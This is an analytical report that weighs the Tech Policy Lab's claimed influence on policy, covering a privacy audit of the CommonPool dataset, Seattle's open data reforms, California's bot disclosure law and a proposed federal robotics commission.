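The audit has looser ties to the Lab than the essay does, and is more accurately described as a study the Lab supported than as a Lab study. The paper's acknowledgments list the Lab among its funders, but none of its six authors lists the Lab as an affiliation. Even Kohno, a co-director of the Lab, is listed under Georgetown. The Tech Policy Lab's *Spring quarter 2026 student and alumni news* (2026) mentions Hong, the first author, and the Lab appears to have made Hutson, a lawyer, a faculty associate later that year.

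The team took a random sample of 12.8 million items, or 0.1% of the collection, and downloaded the pictures in April 2025. About a fifth of the links no longer worked. The team used software to read text in the images and flag names, addresses and identity numbers. The software often flagged random digits as account numbers, so the researchers checked flagged items by hand before counting them.

They found credit cards, driving licences, passports, social security numbers and birth certificates. One picture showed an unconscious child in a hospital bed, and the caption gave the child's full name and condition. They also found 142 items that linked a full name to a person's race, religion or sexual orientation, although many of these people were celebrities.

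The researchers made their most careful estimates for résumés and faces. A search for résumés, CVs and cover letters produced 3,634 images, of which 805 seemed genuine. They matched 168 of these to people with a public online presence, requiring at least three shared details, such as a job title or university. From this they estimated that the full collection contains between 136,000 and 200,000 such images. The number of people is probably smaller, because some documents appeared more than once.

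To test the face blurring, the researchers ran a second face detector on 100,000 random images. They confirmed by hand that 854 of these contained human faces where the makers' tool had found none. That implies between 100 million and 119 million such images in the full collection, though most of the missed faces were too small and blurry to identify easily.

The press made the findings sound more precise than they were. Guo's (2025) report for MIT Technology Review, *A major AI training data set contains millions of examples*, opened by saying that the collection probably holds millions of images of passports, credit cards, birth certificates and other documents. The paper shows that such documents are present but does not estimate how many. Its largest estimate is for unblurred faces. It is unclear whether the collection's makers have replied to the audit.

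### When is data "publicly available"?

The legal analysis covers the European Union's data protection law and the privacy laws of California and Oregon. The European law applies to personal data even when anyone can see it online. The two state laws exempt "publicly available" information, including government records, widely distributed media and information that a company has a reasonable basis to believe a person lawfully made public. An AI developer could argue that anything on an open web page qualifies.

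Hong and colleagues reply that a scraper has no reasonable basis for that belief, because it copies billions of items without checking who posted them or for whom. They found one person's social security number in a picture of a military document. An account with that person's name had posted the picture on social media, but CommonPool had collected it from a different site, where it could remain even if the person deleted the original. About 0.4% of the collection came from another site that now requires a login, and the researchers could not tell whether it did when the scraper visited.

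The argument is strong for leaked documents and for photographs posted by someone other than their subject, but weaker for news pictures and people's own public posts. The paper is inconsistent about these weaker cases. The authors accept in one place that much of the collection could arguably fall within Oregon's exemption, but say in another that the collection "does not qualify". A court might well rule on each item separately.

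California's law covers large businesses, so it would probably not apply to academics who compile a dataset but could apply to a big company that trains a model on it. Companies rarely disclose their training data, and the authors could not determine whether any commercial model had used CommonPool.

The authors urge state attorneys general to enforce the existing laws. They also offer wording for a new one, which the augmented reality paper does not. Under their draft, scraped personal data would not count as publicly available unless the company could show that the person had put it online for everyone and knowingly allowed unrestricted reuse, and that the website's terms clearly permitted scraping.

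They say this would not ban the use of public data outright. But no company could show all that for billions of pictures, so in practice the draft would remove the exemption for most web-scraped training sets. The draft also excludes all sensitive data, which in Oregon includes race, so a caption naming "the first African American president" would not count as publicly available. Companies would probably challenge such a law as a restriction on free speech.

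### What the technical work added

The lawyers' question came from the stop sign experiment. Someone reading the CFAA alone would have had little reason to suspect that a person could control a computer's output without touching the computer. The computer scientists also knew that the stickers and the makeup use similar technical principles, so a court would struggle to distinguish them on technical grounds. The exact success rates mattered less, because Calo and colleagues assumed for the sake of argument that the attacks would work in the real world. Their legal reasoning would have been the same if the stickers had worked half as often.

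Measurements mattered more to the legal analysis in the audit of CommonPool. The dataset's download tool blurs faces, but a test showed that it had missed human faces in nearly 1% of images, and the captions of some of those images contained names. These findings undermine any claim that the makers had taken the data outside privacy law by anonymising it. A lawyer who read only the documentation, which says that the tool blurs faces, might have concluded that the people in the pictures were anonymous.

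Anyone who knows how scrapers work can see that they collect pictures regardless of why people posted them, so the central argument about scrapers did not need an audit. But a legislator deciding whether the problem deserves a new law would want to know whether the collection contains a few résumés or more than 100,000.

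## Seattle, California and Congress: did the advice change policy?

The essay on hacking has no known effect on any law. The Lab claims more influence for three other works: a study of Seattle's public data, an article on automated social media accounts, and a proposal for a federal robotics agency. At least part of the Lab's account of each can be checked against dated documents.

### Seattle's open data

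Many cities publish records online so that residents can check on officials and companies can build services, but the records can also expose the people in them. The Federal Trade Commission reported in 2014 that eight of the nine data brokers it studied used information from governments to build profiles of individuals.

*Push, Pull, and Spill* (Whittington, Calo and colleagues, 2015) traced three ways data leaves Seattle's government. The city "pushes" data when it publishes it on a website. People "pull" data out with public records requests. Data "spills" when hackers steal it, an employee exposes it by accident or a contractor passes it on.

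The team included researchers in law, computer science, information science and urban planning, and it worked closely with the city. It interviewed the staff who release data, analysed the datasets on the city's website and read contracts with outside companies. It also held focus groups and interviews with 38 other people, including residents, privacy activists, city employees and "civic hackers", who build apps from public data as a hobby.

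Participants mostly hoped that open data would make government more accountable, but also described dangers that are hard to see in a single dataset. One city employee pointed out that the routes police cars take could reveal safe houses for victims of domestic violence. Another recalled a colleague using a records request to seek the names of everyone at a meeting of a department's LGBT group. An industry representative suggested a company could find heavy commuters by asking the city for its licence plate records. Yet civic hackers and privacy activists strongly opposed limits on access, fearing that officials would use those limits against people with a legitimate interest in the data.

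The focus groups show what people worried about, but not how common each worry was. The team recruited residents through fliers and Craigslist, and those who took part happened to have unstable jobs or housing. The researchers had also hoped to hear from police officers, firefighters and refuse workers, but could not arrange it with the city.

Seattle had no central list of its datasets, so an official deciding whether to release one could not easily check what it might reveal in combination with others. The first of the paper's seven recommendations was to make such a list. The others were to:

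- have each department submit a plan for managing its data
- set up several levels of governance to deal with problems
- write procedures to follow before and after data leaves the city
- audit the handling of records requests and train staff
- explore giving people access to some data only under certain conditions
- write a standard contract for companies that handle city data.

These are more specific than the advice in the augmented reality paper, because each describes a task that a city office could carry out. Under the last one, the city would also use its power as a large customer to demand better privacy from its suppliers.

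According to the Tech Policy Lab's *Annual Report, 2018* (2018), city managers had carried out all but one of the study's 25 recommendations, and other American cities had adopted them too. The number 25 may come from counting detailed proposals under the seven headings. The Lab did not say which recommendation the city had rejected, name the other cities or cite a city document.

In February 2016, according to the Centre for Public Impact, Seattle's mayor ordered the city to follow a new open data policy. The policy made data "open by preference", which lets officials withhold a dataset that could harm someone. Data-Smart City Solutions' *Privacy and Public Engagement in Seattle's Open Data Policy* describes a network of "open data champions" in the city government, who check datasets before publication for invasive personal details and for risky combinations with other data. This arrangement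 closely matches the study's advice on governance and pre-release procedures.

The timing also fits. Route Fifty's *7 steps to securing open government* (2015), an article for state and local officials, summarised the recommendations about six months before the mayor's order. Data-Smart City Solutions confirms that the city worked with the University of Washington while developing its privacy programme.

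But Seattle had announced a digital privacy initiative in November 2014, months before the focus groups met. Whittington and colleagues wrote that they understood the city was already pursuing "some or all" of their recommendations. Data-Smart City Solutions also credits What Works Cities, a national programme that helps cities use data, with helping to prompt the policy. The researchers probably helped officials design changes that the officials already wanted. That is real influence, but less than the Lab's count of completed recommendations suggests, because the count includes anything the city would have done anyway. The count also doesn't show whether fewer residents came to harm.

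### California's bot disclosure law

A bot here is a program that communicates with people automatically, for example by posting on social media. Concern about bots grew after Russian operators used them to spread propaganda around the 2016 presidential election. In 2018 the California state senator Robert Hertzberg proposed requiring bots to identify themselves.

Lamo and Calo (2019), in *Regulating Bot Speech*, argue that requiring bots to carry labels is riskier than it looks, even though a label does not ban a message or name the person behind it. American courts generally require the government to fit a restriction on speech closely to a specific harm, and no single harm justifies labelling every bot. Some online artists deliberately leave their audience guessing whether an account is human, and a label would spoil the work. Labels may also do little about the worst political bots, because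 thousands of labelled accounts can still flood a discussion or make a politician look popular.

Lamo and Calo worried more about enforcement. Suppose a person uses an anonymous Twitter account to keep criticising a local politician, who reports it as an unlabelled bot. That person may have to reveal their identity to prove they are human. The Supreme Court has protected anonymous political speech, and in 1995 it struck down an Ohio law that required names on campaign leaflets. Lamo and Calo also feared that platforms or foreign governments would block all bots once the law had made them easy to identify.

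The article advised governments to try existing laws first, and then to regulate only certain kinds of bots in certain settings for stated reasons. It also called for a way for people to prove they were human without giving their names. Both authors came from the law school, so the article provides little evidence about the value of combining disciplines.

The Lab has described the article's effect with varying confidence. In the opening letter of its 2018 report, the directors write that the Lab's work "influenced" the bill. Later in the report, the Lab describes work covered by The New York Times in July as "apparently resulting in changes" to the bill's language. The Lab uses the more cautious version again in its ten-year report.

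SB 1001 began in February 2018 as a minor measure about returning wine to sellers, and Hertzberg replaced its text in March (CalMatters, *SB 1001*, 2018). The first dated version of the article, Lamo and Calo (2018), followed in July on SSRN, a website where scholars share drafts.

| Date in 2018 | Event |
|---|---|
| March 14 | The bill now covers any bot used to mislead people about being human. Large platforms must investigate reports of bots within 72 hours. |
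| April | The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, objects on free speech grounds. |
| June 21 | Legislators limit the bill to deception meant to influence a sale or a vote, and remove the platforms' duties. |
| July 16 | The first dated version of the article and the New York Times story appear. |
| August 24 | Legislators change the definition of "bot". |
| September 28 | The governor signs the bill. |

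The amendment closest to Lamo and Calo's advice, which limited the bill to sales and votes, came 25 days before the first dated version of their article. The newspaper coverage cannot have caused it. An earlier draft could have reached legislators in Sacramento, since Lamo and Calo thank participants in a robotics law workshop held at Stanford that April, but the Lab does not claim that it did.

The August amendment did come after the article. It defined a bot as an automated account for which "all or substantially all" of the actions or posts are not the result of a person. This definition excludes accounts whose owners only schedule a few posts. It also deals with accounts run partly by a person and partly by a program. Lamo and Calo write in a footnote to the published article that such accounts pose special difficulties, which they do not address.

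Objections from EFF and business groups better explain the June amendment. EFF wrote to legislators in April that the bill would discourage uses of bots "ranging from poetry to political speech", according to CapRadio's *Bot Bill Moves Ahead in California Legislature But Not Without Opposition* (2018). According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1001* (2018), Hertzberg had agreed by April 24 to change the definition of a bot, after opponents called it too broad. After the signing, EFF wrote that it had urged legislators to amend the bill and had worked with Hertzberg's office to remove its "dangerous elements".

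EFF has its own reasons to claim credit, and its account contains at least one mistake. EFF says the law covers only platforms with at least 10 million monthly American visitors, but the ban applies on any public website. In the final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1001* (2018), that number defines "online platform", a term that appears only in a clause relieving service providers of any duty. Still, EFF's claim of influence has support that the Lab's lacks, because the Assembly's analysis of the bill quotes EFF on the lawful uses of bots. The two explanations may also overlap, since Lamo and Calo thank EFF for engaging with their work.

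California did not take the advice that most set Lamo and Calo apart from other advisers, which would have been easier to trace to them. They point out in the published article that the law gives people no way to prove they are human without revealing who they are. In an opinion piece for BuzzFeed News, they suggested that governments might hold platforms accountable for doing too little about bots, but legislators had just removed the platforms' duties.

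Legislators also kept the clause on elections despite Calo's objection. The Next Web (2018) quotes Calo asking whether a citizen whose bot criticised an official's record on climate change would break the law once the official ran for re-election. *I Smell a Bot*, a comment in the Houston Law Review, also treats the clause as a weak point in any court challenge to the law. After the law passed, Calo was still asking whether it would discourage people from running political or commercial bots, according to Stanford CIS's *A California law now means chatbots have to disclose they’re not human*.

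The evidence for the Lab's influence on the bill is therefore weak. The amendments protected artists and satirists, but also left people free to run unlabelled bots for many other purposes. This freedom mattered less in 2019, when Lamo and Calo wrote that telling a person from a bot was "not hard". By 2025 legislators were considering a new disclosure bill, and the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 410* (2025) cites the rapid advance of generative AI since the first law.

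### A federal robotics commission

In 2014 the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, published Calo's *The Case for a Federal Robotics Commission*. Calo argued that robots would raise similar problems for many agencies, few of which had the engineers to deal with them. When drivers complained that their Toyotas were accelerating by themselves, for example, the Department of Transportation had to ask NASA to examine the cars' electronics.

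Calo's commission would be a permanent agency with technical experts on staff. It would support research, advise other agencies and lawmakers, bring companies and officials together, and give courts its views on cases involving robots. Calo did not want it to begin as a regulator with broad enforcement powers. Adam Thierer, then at the Mercatus Center, objected that a new agency could still end up issuing precautionary rules that slowed innovation.

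In its ten-year report, the Lab places this paper at the start of a sequence of events. In January 2018, an unnamed "prominent tech policy center" discussed a proposal for a federal AI office or commission. Congress then passed the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, which led to the National AI Advisory Committee in 2022.

The committee is much weaker than the body Calo proposed. Its members are outside experts from universities, companies and other organisations, who advise the president and the federal office that coordinates AI policy. It has no research budget and no staff of engineers to lend to other agencies. If the Department of Transportation needed help with another case like Toyota's, the committee could recommend that the government hire experts, but it could not send any. The Lab's report credits the 2014 paper with "the idea of creating a federal advisory committee for AI",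 which makes the two bodies sound more alike than they are.

Even a closer match would not show that Calo's paper led Congress to act. Legislators had many other reasons to do so by 2020. The White House had published reports on AI in 2016, China had announced a national AI plan in 2017, and Congress had created a commission on AI and national security in 2018. Advisory committees are also a standard response to a new subject, and the federal government has about a thousand of them.

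A sponsor who credited the paper, or a bill that copied an unusual feature of it, would be better evidence. The Lab comes closest in its 2018 report, where it claims that legislation "drew on" the paper, but it does not name the bill or quote anyone involved. The directors' letter mentions a bill for an AI advisory committee, probably the one that Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington introduced in December 2017. Contact is plausible because Cantwell represents the Lab's home state, but the meeting on AI that the Lab reported having with her took place three months after she introduced the bill. In 2016 the Lab had also co-hosted the first of four White House workshops on AI, which gave federal officials a chance to hear Calo's ideas but does not prove that they used them.

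Calo, a law professor, was the paper's only author. Even if someone proved that it had inspired the committee, that would show little about the Lab's method of combining disciplines.

### Awards and outside judgments

Outside bodies have praised the Lab, mostly for things other than its effect on policy. In 2022 Bloomberg Law, a legal research company, gave it an award for innovation in legal education. According to the Lab, the judges looked for original programmes with new teaching methods, practical learning or new technology. The award is evidence that the Lab trains students in an unusual way, but the judges did not assess whether legislators had followed its advice or whether the resulting laws worked.

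Most of the other honours in the ten-year report are for research, and some are for work older than the Lab. A conference on networked computer systems gave a team a "Test of Time" award for a study of online tracking published in 2012, a year before the Lab opened. A co-director won a Golden Goose Award, which recognises scientific research with unexpected benefits, for work on car security that also began before 2013. Forbes included the Lab in a list of 20 "social impact platforms" for its focus on making AI and digital tools beneficial. The listing shows that the Lab has a good reputation, but not what it has changed.

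Invitations are somewhat better evidence, because they come from people who make or advise on policy. The World Bank's president appointed a co-director of the Lab to chair a panel that reviews complaints about the bank's handling of personal data. Lab researchers have also briefed JASON, a group of scientists who advise the American government, on adversarial machine learning. Officials evidently value what the Lab's members know, but someone would have to ask those officials how they used the advice.

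It is unclear whether anyone outside the Lab has evaluated the advice's effect on policy. Seattle would be the easiest place to start, since an evaluator could ask city officials which of the 25 recommendations they had already planned, which they adopted because of the study, and which they still follow.
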